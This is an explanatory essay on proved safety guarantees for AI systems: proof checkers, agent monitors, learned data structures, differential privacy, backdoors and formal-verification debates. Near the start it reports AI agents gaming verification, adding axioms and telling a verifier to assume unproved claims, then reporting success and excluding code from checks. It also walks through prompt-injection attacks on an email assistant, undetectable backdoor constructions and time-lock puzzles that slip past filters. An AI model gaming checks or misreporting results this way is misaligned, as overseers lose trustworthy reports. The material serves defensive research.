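An axiom is a statement the checker accepts without proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that a model can "prove" any claim if it can add that claim as an axiom. One of the xv6 agents changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get around a bug it had not recognised. Philipp's agent told the verifier to assume claims it couldn't prove, then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from verification in many places instead.

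Proof assistants can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the xv6 build checks this list. Checking the list doesn't help if the proof checker has a bug that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, because such a proof can be extended to prove anything, including "this program is safe".

Researchers found several such bugs in Lean during 2026. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, describes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. The disproof listed no axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted it. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, reports in its release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), that the proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

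In September, Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more ways to prove a false statement, all found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda had one of the same flaws, so separately written checkers can still share a flaw. The attacks need deliberately constructed input, so they are a minor concern for people checking their own work, such as the developers of the Lean-based agent interpreter LLMbda, but a serious one for anyone who accepts proofs from a model that may be hostile.

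The code around the kernel matters too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently accepting a nonsensical proof because of a flaw in a function that handles text. jmason.ie (2026) quotes a report that testing of a Lean-verified program found a denial-of-service bug that no specification had ruled out and a memory error in the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

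*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) gives three remedies for checker bugs: recheck the proof with an independent verifier, prove the checker correct, or keep the checker small enough for people to inspect. A proof about the checker needs a checker of its own, so something must always be taken on trust. For Lean, a tool called comparator checks untrusted proofs and permits only a conservative set of axioms. The bug behind the Collatz proof could still get past comparator, but Reservoir, Lean's package index, has instructions for making comparator use the nanoda checker as well. An attacker then needs a flaw in both checkers. Lean Kernel Arena compares more than a dozen checkers, which should make shared flaws easier to find.

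### Proofs for individual actions

An agent could attach a proof to each action for the monitor to check. This adds nothing for simple rules. If Alice's policy allows email only to certain people, the monitor can look up the recipient without a proof.

A proof becomes useful when the action is a program. Suppose Alice's assistant writes a script to rename thousands of invoices, and her policy allows such scripts to change only files in the invoice folder and forbids them from sending anything. A monitor cannot always determine from the code whether a script obeys this policy, but it can check a proof that the script does. If an injection makes the assistant add a line that emails the invoices to an attacker, the assistant cannot produce a valid proof, and the monitor does not run the script. Necula notes that a producer can make a proof easier by adding run-time checks. Here, the script could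 confirm that each file is in the invoice folder before renaming it.

The proof must start from facts that the monitor has established itself. If the assistant could assert that a folder contains only invoices, that claim would act as an extra axiom. The monitor's facts must also still be true when the script runs, because another program might replace the invoice folder with a link to Alice's private files after the monitor has checked the proof.

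Proof checking has to be fast enough to run before every action. Necula's checker took milliseconds for small programs, whereas building and checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. This approach is therefore most plausible for short scripts with simple policies.

### Proving which model ran

Some cryptographic proofs show that an output came from a particular model and input. Secure hardware can provide similar evidence by signing a record of the software it ran. A customer could use either method to detect whether a company has secretly substituted a cheaper model.

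Neither method shows that the output is safe. In the attack on Alice, the genuine model produced the harmful web request, so the evidence would be valid and her account number would still leak. Necula made the same objection to relying on code signatures, since a trusted programmer can make mistakes or act maliciously.

Attestation can support a safety proof when a monitor runs on someone else's computer. Secure hardware could give Alice evidence that the computer is running the monitor she expects, but she would need a separate proof that this monitor enforces her policy.

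## Learned data structures with worst-case guarantees

Some databases use a small model to guess where a record is, or whether it exists, and rely on conventional code to limit the harm from a wrong guess, so the model's output doesn't need to be proved correct. An attacker may still be able to cause more errors, slow the system down or fill its memory. Researchers have proved limits on this damage for some designs, using the kind of security game found in cryptography.

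### Ordinary and learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a list of malicious web addresses. It accepts every member of the set, but it also accepts a few non-members, which are called false positives.

The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, the software applies k hash functions, each of which turns the address into a position in the array, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, it checks the positions that the hash functions give for that address and accepts the address if every bit there is 1. If a fraction ρ of the bits are 1, a non-member passes with probability ρᵏ. With 10 bits per member and 7 hash functions, that probability is about 0.8%.

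*The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) proposed putting a classifier in front of a backup Bloom filter. The classifier accepts high-scoring items and sends the rest to the backup, which stores only the members that the classifier misses. The system therefore still recognises every member, and the backup can be much smaller than a filter for the whole set.

Let Fm be the probability that the classifier wrongly accepts a non-member, and Fb the backup's false-positive rate. A non-member can pass in two ways. The classifier accepts it with probability Fm, or sends it on with probability 1 − Fm, after which the backup accepts it with probability Fb. The overall rate is therefore

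F = Fm + (1 − Fm) · Fb.

Fm is an average, and it depends on which items people look up. Mitzenmacher (2019), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching*, gives an example in which the set contains 500 numbers between 1,000 and 2,000, and 500 others from anywhere below a million. The classifier accepts every number between 1,000 and 2,000, about 500 of which are not members. If Fb is 0.0005, the rates are:

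| Non-members that people look up | Fm | F |
|---|---|---|
| Any below 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| Any below 100,000 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 |
| Only those between 1,000 and 2,000 | 1 | 1 |

Mitzenmacher's own totals for the first two rows are 0.0004 and 0.0022, which seem to undercount the non-members in the narrow range. An attacker can choose the queries in the last row. Mitzenmacher proves that the rate on a test set predicts the future rate if future queries come from the same distribution, but an attacker's queries do not.

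Finding such inputs can be easy. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes an earlier attack in which the adversary finds one accepted item and makes small changes to it. The classifier tends to give similar items similar scores, so it accepts many of the variants too.

*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) tested a simpler attack that recorded a filter's false positives and repeated them. As the repeated queries rose from 2% to 10% of the total, the learned filters' error rates rose too. An adaptive filter, which corrects each mistake after making it, had error rates up to 1,000 times lower. The learned filters also took up to 10,000 times as long to answer, because they ran a model for each query.

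### A game against the attacker

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, define security for ordinary filters as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a set of n members.
2. The software builds a filter for the set, using random choices that the attacker cannot see.
3. The attacker makes up to t queries, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers.
4. The attacker names an item that is neither a member nor an earlier query, and wins if the filter accepts it.

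The filter is secure if the attacker's chance of winning is at most ε. The fourth step requires a fresh item because the attacker could otherwise win by repeating a known false positive.

An ordinary filter is insecure if the attacker knows its hash functions, because the attacker can build a copy of the filter and search it for false positives. Naor and Yogev prevent this with a keyed pseudorandom permutation, which scrambles items in a way that looks random to anyone without the secret key. The filter scrambles each member before storing it and each query before looking it up.

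The proof first replaces the keyed permutation with a truly random one. An attacker with limited computing power can tell the difference only with negligible probability. Under a random permutation, every fresh item lands on a random unused point, so earlier answers don't help the attacker choose a better item. The attacker therefore wins with probability at most ε plus a negligible amount.

The key adds only its own length to the filter's memory, which is 16 bytes for a 128-bit key. Naor and Yogev also built a version that uses the AES cipher. On processors with built-in support for AES, it ran about as fast as insecure filters.

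The theorem still allows false positives. Suppose an email system uses a filter with ε = 1% as its list of approved senders. A spammer who tries 10,000 new addresses should get about 100 past it. The theorem also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but Naor and Yogev show that the assumption is unavoidable for any filter that saves memory and withstands every efficient attacker.

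### Making a learned filter secure

Scrambling the input with a pseudorandom permutation would make the classifier useless, because it would destroy the patterns, such as length and punctuation, that the classifier uses to recognise malicious addresses. Scrambling only the backup's input doesn't help either, because an attacker can look for items that the classifier accepts, which never reach the backup.

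Almashaqbeh and colleagues solve this by using the classifier only to route inputs, not to accept them. It reads the original input and chooses which of two keyed Bloom filters will check it. Filter A stores the members with high scores, and filter B stores those with low scores. Every false positive now comes from A or B, so the attacker's chance of winning is at most the higher of their two false positive rates, plus a negligible amount.

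Suppose a learned filter uses m bits, of which m_C are for the backup. Their theorem states that a keyed version with m + m_C + 2λ bits limits the attacker's chance of success to ε plus a negligible amount, for any number of queries an efficient attacker could make. The attacker may inspect the classifier and the stored bits, and even poison the training data. The proof assumes that pseudorandom permutations exist, that both keys stay secret, and that the set does not change after the software builds the filter.

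The memory figure seems too low when the classifier is good. Suppose the classifier recognises 800,000 of a million members. The original backup filter stores the other 200,000 in 2 million bits, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The theorem allows another 2 million bits for filter A, which has to store the 800,000 recognised members. At 2.5 bits each, its false-positive rate is about 30%. Reducing this to 0.8% would take 8 million bits, and the two filters together would then be as large as an ordinary filter for the whole set.

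The design can still help honest users. If the classifier sends 1% of their non-member queries to A, their average false-positive rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.8%, or about 1.1%. An ordinary filter with the same 4 million bits, not counting the classifier's memory, would have a rate of about 15%. But an attacker who targets A gets a false positive 30% of the time.

Almashaqbeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they modelled a filter for 1.7 million web addresses in 2 megabytes. Using an assumed classifier, they calculated that their design had a lower error rate than a keyed ordinary filter only when less than half of the queries came from an attacker. In their experiments on real web addresses, which involved no attacker, the learned designs usually had lower error rates for the same memory.

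In a stricter game, the attacker may decline to guess. A correct guess earns 1/ε and a wrong one loses 1/(1 − ε), so random guessing earns nothing on average. A filter that occasionally fails completely is insecure in this game if the attacker can tell when it has failed. A second design, based on a different kind of filter, is secure in this game.

### Attacks on learned indexes

A database index finds a record's position in sorted data. The traditional choice is a B-tree, which narrows the search at each level, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of records. A learned index predicts the position from the record's key (here, the value the data is sorted by), then searches nearby. In tests by Kraska and colleagues, learned indexes were up to three times as fast as a B-tree and up to 100 times smaller.

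A bad prediction makes the search longer but doesn't change its result, so attackers aim to waste time or memory. Adding one key moves every larger key up by one position, so a few well-chosen keys can make the data much harder to model.

Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, were the first to attack a learned index by adding keys before training. They increased the prediction error of a two-stage index up to 300-fold, but could not measure the effect on speed because the original index's optimised code was not public.

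Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, attacked a learned index that has proved worst-case guarantees. The PGM-index approximates the positions of keys with straight-line segments, and its size depends on how many segments it needs. The attack added 10% more keys, which made the index up to 120 times larger and lookups up to 22% slower. The same attack made a B+-tree, a common kind of B-tree, only about 10% larger and hardly affected its speed.

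The index that grew 120-fold was tiny to begin with and reached only 1.2 megabytes, compared with 15.6 for the B+-tree. On the other real datasets, the PGM-index grew 1.5 to 6.7 times and also stayed smaller than the B+-tree. On one dataset, however, its lookups slowed from 0.80 to 0.96 microseconds, making them about as slow as the B+-tree's. Sato and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the number of segments any attacker could create by adding the same number of keys. This limit was never more than 1.92 times the number their own attack created, so an administrator could use the method to bound the damage in advance.

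ALEX, an index that retrains as data arrives, has no such worst-case guarantee. Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024), in *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, crashed it by repeatedly inserting the same key. When part of the index becomes too slow, ALEX splits that part's range of keys in half. If the repeated key is 13 and the range is 10 to 20, every copy ends up between 10 and 15 after the first split and between 12.5 and 15 after the second. The splits never separate the copies, but they keep doubling a table of pointers until memory runs out. This took between 423 and 692 insertions on machines with 64 to 384 gigabytes of memory.

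Yang and colleagues then changed ALEX to enlarge the overloaded part instead of splitting it. This stopped the memory attack but made the index more vulnerable to another attack, in which inserting clusters of nearby keys forces it to retrain repeatedly. That attack reduced the modified index's throughput by a factor of up to 1,641, compared with up to 12 for the original ALEX in the tests where the original didn't run out of memory first.

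### Restoring the classical worst case

In Kraska and colleagues' original proposal, the software measures the largest error of each final-stage model after training it, and replaces the model with a B-tree if that error exceeds a threshold. If the data is so hard to learn that every model exceeds the threshold, the result is almost entirely a B-tree. An attacker can therefore take away the learned index's advantage but can't make lookups much worse than a B-tree's. The software checks the errors only when it trains the index, so it would have to repeat the check for an index that accepts new data.

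Learned indexes may not be able to do much better than a B-tree in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for the Algorithmic Complexity of Learned Indexes* (2026) proves that, for most known designs, the worst-case lookup time grows at least as fast as a B+-tree's unless the index uses nearly as much space as the data.

A limit on lookup time also doesn't protect privacy. *Learned Systems Security* (2022) found that users of a shared index could learn about the distribution of each other's keys by timing queries for their own.

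### Renting or buying skis

Researchers have proved similar limits for algorithms that use predictions to make decisions. In the standard example, a skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who knew the length would pay the smaller of b and the number of days. One who fully trusts a model's prediction of the length can pay far more. If b is 100 and the model predicts 10 days but the season lasts 1,000, a skier who keeps renting pays 1,000 instead of 100.

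Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2018), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, limit this risk with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb. Otherwise, the skier waits until day b/λ. With b = 100 and λ = 0.5, the costs are:

| Prediction | Day to buy | Cost if the prediction is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days or more | 50 | 149, when the best possible is 100 | 149, when the best possible is 50 |
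| Fewer than 100 days | 200 | The best possible | 299, when the best possible is 100 |

The cost is at most 1 + λ times the best possible if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times however wrong it is. With λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. To see why, consider a skier who buys on day λb and pays about λb + b. If the season is long, the best possible cost is b, so the ratio is 1 + λ. If the season ends the day the skier buys, the best possible cost is λb, so the ratio is 1 + 1/λ.

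A skier who ignores the prediction and buys on day 100 pays at most about twice the lowest possible cost. If the skier uses the prediction with λ = 0.5, an attacker who controls the prediction can raise this worst case to three times the lowest possible cost. Anyone who expects such an attack might do better without the model.

*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reduces this risk. When the prediction is below 100 days, its algorithm buys on day 100 instead of day 200. The cost is still the best possible if the prediction is right, and the worst-case cost falls from about 3 times the best possible to about 2 times.

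### What makes these guarantees possible

In all these examples, the right answer has an exact mathematical definition. An address is in the set or it isn't, a record has one position, and the skier's lowest possible cost is a single number. Each problem also has a classical method that works without the model, much as a backup controller can stop a car without the neural network. The proofs therefore don't need a certified bound on the model's accuracy.

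Alice's email assistant has neither advantage, because its task has no exact specification and no classical algorithm can summarise her mail well.

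## Where proved guarantees fail

Several of the failures described so far can be fixed. CaMeL's interpreter missed a kind of leak that LLMbda's rules catch, some verifiers ignored rounding errors, and people wrote incomplete policies and specifications. Other failures can occur even when the theorem is correct and the software matches it, either because one of the proof's assumptions is false or because the theorem doesn't cover the harm.

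### Text with the wrong label

Suppose Alice copies a prompt for sorting her inbox from a web page and pastes it into her assistant. An attacker wrote the prompt, and one line tells the assistant to change her landlord's saved bank details. The software labels everything in Alice's request as trusted, so in CaMeL the privileged model would read that line as part of her request and write it into the plan. The system still has control-flow integrity as defined, because the plan depends only on text labelled trusted, even though the attacker chose the action.

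The damage depends on which label is wrong. If the pasted line contained an instruction to fetch the attacker's page with Alice's account number in the address, FIDES would block the request, because the account number is still labeled "secret". Alice's two-state policy would allow it, because pasting text doesn't move the session out of its clean state.

Tools can mislabel data on their own. A rule that marks mail from Alice's colleagues as trusted also marks a stranger's text as trusted when a colleague forwards it. Narisetty et al. expect deployments to fail at boundaries like this, where somebody has to decide which header, passage or upstream agent to trust, and they found that every system they surveyed leaves this decision under-specified.

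Developers can make the mistakes less dangerous by choosing strict defaults, which at worst block useful work. If an unlabelled weather tool counts as "untrusted, secret" by default, the assistant can't make web requests, and the developer would soon notice. Under a permissive default, a missing label may go unnoticed until an attack. The interface could also treat pasted text as untrusted until Alice approves it, but she might well approve the prompt, since she pasted it for the assistant to follow.

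### A false summary

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarize quotes from three builders. One builder has hidden an instruction in his file for the model to say that the other two have poor safety records. The assistant reads the three files and shows Alice the summary, and the policy permits each of these calls. The labels correctly mark the summary as untrusted, but they don't prevent it from being false. If Alice then tells the assistant to pay the dishonest builder a deposit, that instruction comes from her, not from the builder's file.

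According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers say they do not aim to prevent this kind of harm. This harm will probably matter more as people act on more text that agents write.

A summary has to depend on the documents it summarises, so no theorem can require it to be independent of them. The builder could lie about his own firm without an injection, but the injection also lets him influence what Alice reads about his competitors. The map-reduce pattern can prevent this by using a separate quarantined model to read each quote. The paragraph about one builder then depends only on that builder's file and Alice's request, whatever the models do. Ordinary code can print each paragraph under the name of its file and sort the prices. The guarantee no longer holds if another model reads all three paragraphs and writes a recommendation, since one of them may pass on the injection.

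### When the surrounding software leaks

A guarantee can also hold for one component but not for the system around it. The best measurements of this come from research on training data privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the result of a computation. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible results,

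Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding Alice's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the factor is about 3,000. The standard training method, DP-SGD, limits how far any single record can move the model at each step, then adds random noise.

Developers usually clean the data before they train, and one common step is to remove near-duplicates. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, turned this step into an attack that reveals whether a particular image was in the training data:

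1. The attacker makes many altered copies of the target image. The software treats two images as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.9. Each copy has a similarity of 0.9 to the target but only 0.81 to the other copies.
2. The attacker gets the copies into the training data, all with the same wrong label.
3. The software removes duplicates. If the target is present, nearly all the copies disappear. Otherwise they all stay.
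4. The attacker queries the trained model on the copies. If it confidently gives the wrong label, it learned from them, so the target was absent.

DP-SGD still limits the influence of every record it receives, but the target record now determines whether 256 other records reach it, and the proof doesn't cover that effect. When Debenedetti and colleagues set ε to 1, 1.5 and 3, they estimated that the true values for the whole system were at least 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively. An increase from 1 to 7.5 raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to about 1,800. They trained only 128 models, too few to observe such large factors directly, so the higher estimates must depend on a statistical model of the results. The estimates still show that the stated guarantee does not hold for the whole system.

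The attack is also strong when training is not private. The table shows the share of training images that attackers identified while wrongly flagging one absent image in 10,000:

| What the software removes | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.3% | – |
| Every copy, exact or near | 79.3% | 98.0% |
| All but one of the exact copies | 31.8% | 40.9% |
| All but one of the near-duplicates | 2.9% | 90.4% |

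The new attack needed one inserted image per target, except in the last row, where it needed eight. The attacker must already have the target image and be able to add data to the training set, which is realistic for data collected from the web but less so for a hospital's records.

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend removing duplicates despite the attack, because keeping them would be worse. Models are more likely to memorise repeated data, and the privacy parameter ε grows with the number of copies. With ε = 1, a record that appears ten times has an effective ε of 10, so removing all ten copies could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 22,000.

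Software that runs after training can leak too. Some products filter a model's output to stop it from reproducing training data word for word. An attacker can prompt the model to repeat a guess many times, and if the output doesn't continue the pattern, the filter has probably matched the guess. In a simulation, Debenedetti and colleagues added 1,000 private login keys to the Bloom filter behind such a system but not to the model's training data. They recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average. Private training wouldn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the filter. A keyed Bloom filter wouldn't prevent it either, because it protects against false positives and this attacker is looking for strings that are in the filter.

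A security filter can reveal what other users have submitted. One defence records everybody's queries and rejects any that closely resemble an earlier one, since attackers often submit many similar inputs. Anyone can then test whether somebody else has submitted a particular image by submitting it too and seeing whether it is rejected. In an experiment with 2,000 images, this test identified all 1,000 that other users had submitted, with no false alarms.

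### Accounting for the whole pipeline

The remedy is to prove the guarantee for the whole pipeline, starting with the data as collected. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculate how much privacy the cleaning step costs. Let p be the largest number of records that one person's record can cause the software to change, and η the distance by which it moves each one. For a statistic released with a common kind of random noise, and with the data and the statistic suitably scaled, the overall parameter is at most

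ε(1 + ηp).

Two ordinary ways of cleaning data can raise the parameter by very different amounts. If the largest group of near-duplicates has ten members, p is 20. Deleting duplicates counts as a change of η = 1, so the parameter rises to 21ε. Replacing each member of a tight group with the group's average might give η = 0.01, so the parameter rises only to 1.2ε.

For a dataset like the one in the attack, p can be as large as the dataset, which makes the bound useless. Hu and colleagues handle such cases by having the software check, with added noise, how close the data is to a dangerous arrangement, and stop if it is too close. They work this out in full for a method of compressing data and say the same approach applies to other steps, including deduplication.

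Some filters don't weaken DP-SGD's privacy guarantee. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) prove this for filters that compare a record with the others only through the model that DP-SGD has trained so far. Two datasets that differ in one record still differ in at most one after such filtering. Deduplication doesn't meet this condition because it compares records directly.

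Private data can leak even when it is kept out of training. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) studied the case where developers use a private dataset only to choose which public data to train on. An attacker who planted a few specially made samples in the public data could learn from the finished model who was in the private set. Making the selection step differentially private reduced the leak.

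The proof for the training step can also analyze a different computation from the one that runs. DP-SGD often divides its noisy sum by the size of the dataset or batch, but Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that the usual proof omits this division. Adding Alice's record increases the size by one, so the noise is slightly smaller after the division. An attacker can learn almost nothing about this change from a single number, but a model with millions of parameters provides millions of samples of the noise. In tests on small datasets, four implementations leaked more than the usual guarantee allows. Dividing by a constant chosen without looking at the data would avoid the problem.

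A correct guarantee may also protect a unit smaller than one person's data. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, counted after documents are sampled and packed into sequences. Repeated sequences count separately, and the sampling could include a document up to seven times. Someone whose short document appeared seven times would have an effective ε of up to 14, which allows the document to change the probability of a given training result by a factor of about 1.2 million. The developers tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text, so typical privacy is probably much better than this worst case. The guarantee also leaves out the tokenizer, which was not trained privately.

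### Backdoors that no test can find

A company that buys a trained model is trusting whoever trained it. A dishonest trainer could add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give whatever answer the trainer wants.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. One construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks whether its input contains a valid signature, perhaps hidden in the least significant bits of an image's pixels. If it does, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the two differ.

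A tester who can read the model's weights might spot the code that checks signatures. Another construction hides the backdoor from this tester too, in models that compute randomly chosen features of their input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker tampers only with the random choices. The proof needs stronger cryptographic assumptions and does not extend to today's language models.

The theorem rules out an efficient test that separates clean models of these kinds from backdoored ones. It therefore also rules out a verifier that can quickly prove that the clean models resist small changes to their inputs. Such a verifier would have to fail on the backdoored models, which don't resist those changes, and so it would separate the two. But the theorem doesn't invalidate a completed proof about a particular network. When a solver proves that the car's controller meets its specification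 for every permitted sensor reading, the proof covers any of those readings that might trigger a backdoor.

Sometimes a buyer can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. As a simple illustration, suppose the right answers follow a rule f for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The model is right for 99% of inputs but might contain a backdoor. To find f(x), the buyer picks a random r and computes

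model(x + r) − model(r).

Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. Each answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the buyer can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common result. The method depends on a known mathematical structure in the right answers, and nobody knows a comparable structure for what an email means.

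A reference monitor can restrict what a model does even if nobody has detected or removed the model's backdoor, because the theorem about the monitor holds for every model. Systems that fix a plan in advance are more exposed. CaMeL, for example, relies on its privileged model to write a sensible program, and a backdoored model could write a harmful one on a certain date without reading any untrusted text. CaMeL would still apply its policies to each call, so the damage would depend on how strict those policies were.

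### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Many companies put a small filter that takes little compute in front of a large model. Ball and colleagues prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some models for which no such filter can work.

The argument about prompts uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Suppose a puzzle takes a billion steps to open, and the filter can run only a million steps on each prompt. The attacker puts a harmful request inside the puzzle. The filter cannot distinguish this prompt from one that hides a harmless request, so it must allow both or block both. The larger model can open the puzzle and act on the request. Ball and colleagues also identify a setting in which no efficient filter can reliably recognise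 harmful outputs.

These results show that such models exist, not that every filter fails on every model or that ordinary attackers need puzzles. They assume that the filter cannot look inside the model and has less computing power than the model. A filter as powerful as the model could solve the puzzle itself, but it would need about as much computing power to run as the model does.

A monitor on Alice's assistant can refuse to send secret data to a public address without opening the puzzle, however the model came to propose the request. It can also enforce "send mail only to Alice's accountant" by checking the address. The difficulty returns when a policy depends on meaning. To enforce "never send harmful advice", the monitor must judge a text that the model may have disguised.

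### How far proofs can reach into the world

Some researchers hope to prove much broader claims about what AI systems will do to people and the physical world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks whether an AI system meets the specification within that model. Dickson disputes the main premises of this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024).

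One premise of these guarantees is that engineers can describe the relevant part of the world as a formal system. Dickson replies that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers verified that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. He is right that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world, but a conditional proof can still be worth having. For example, the designers of the car in the cross-wind know from the theorem that they need to measure the wind and the sensor error.

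The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson argues that this would require simulating years of a virus's behavior in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* agrees, saying the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

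A narrower claim avoids this problem. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list, the machine's software can compare each order with the list, and a proof about this comparison requires no model of the human body. This check would not stop somebody from making a new pathogen. Dickson's other example, misinformation, is the false-summary problem on a larger scale. It has no such narrow version, because even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

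Dickson also objects that nobody can measure the world in enough detail to start an accurate simulation. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a millionth of a human brain. This is a strong argument against simulating people, but many safety proofs need only a few bounds. The braking proof uses the car's speed, the gap ahead and the weakest braking expected, and doesn't depend on what the driver is thinking.

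Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do much of the work of proving systems safe. Dickson accepted that AI would help write proofs, and projects such as the verification of xv6 have since confirmed this. He doubted that even AI as capable as human experts would help much with modelling and specification, since experts have already spent millions of hours on them. This seems to be his weakest argument, because a million copies of such a system could do a million hours of work in an hour. But the copies would still have to wait for experiments, and people would still have to decide what counts as harm.

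The remaining premise is that anyone could check a finished proof with minimal trust. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden circuits or manufacturing defects. The user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, and attestation can show which software a server is running. Both reduce the problem, but the buyer still has to trust whoever made the hardware.

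The dispute is partly about what should count as a guarantee. Dickson attacks the hope of proving that failures never happen, and says that an estimated failure rate is much less interesting. But in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark asks for "quantitative safety bounds" and compares them with the requirements for selling drugs. Regulators judge drugs largely on trials, so this comparison supports statistical evidence as much as proof.

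The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that uses a world model and proofs to check what other AI systems propose to do in particular applications, such as running an electricity grid. Many of Dickson's objections are weaker for a grid, because engineers already model grids in detail, measure them continuously and know which voltages and frequencies are safe. Building a gatekeeper for a grid would not show that anyone could build one for a chatbot.
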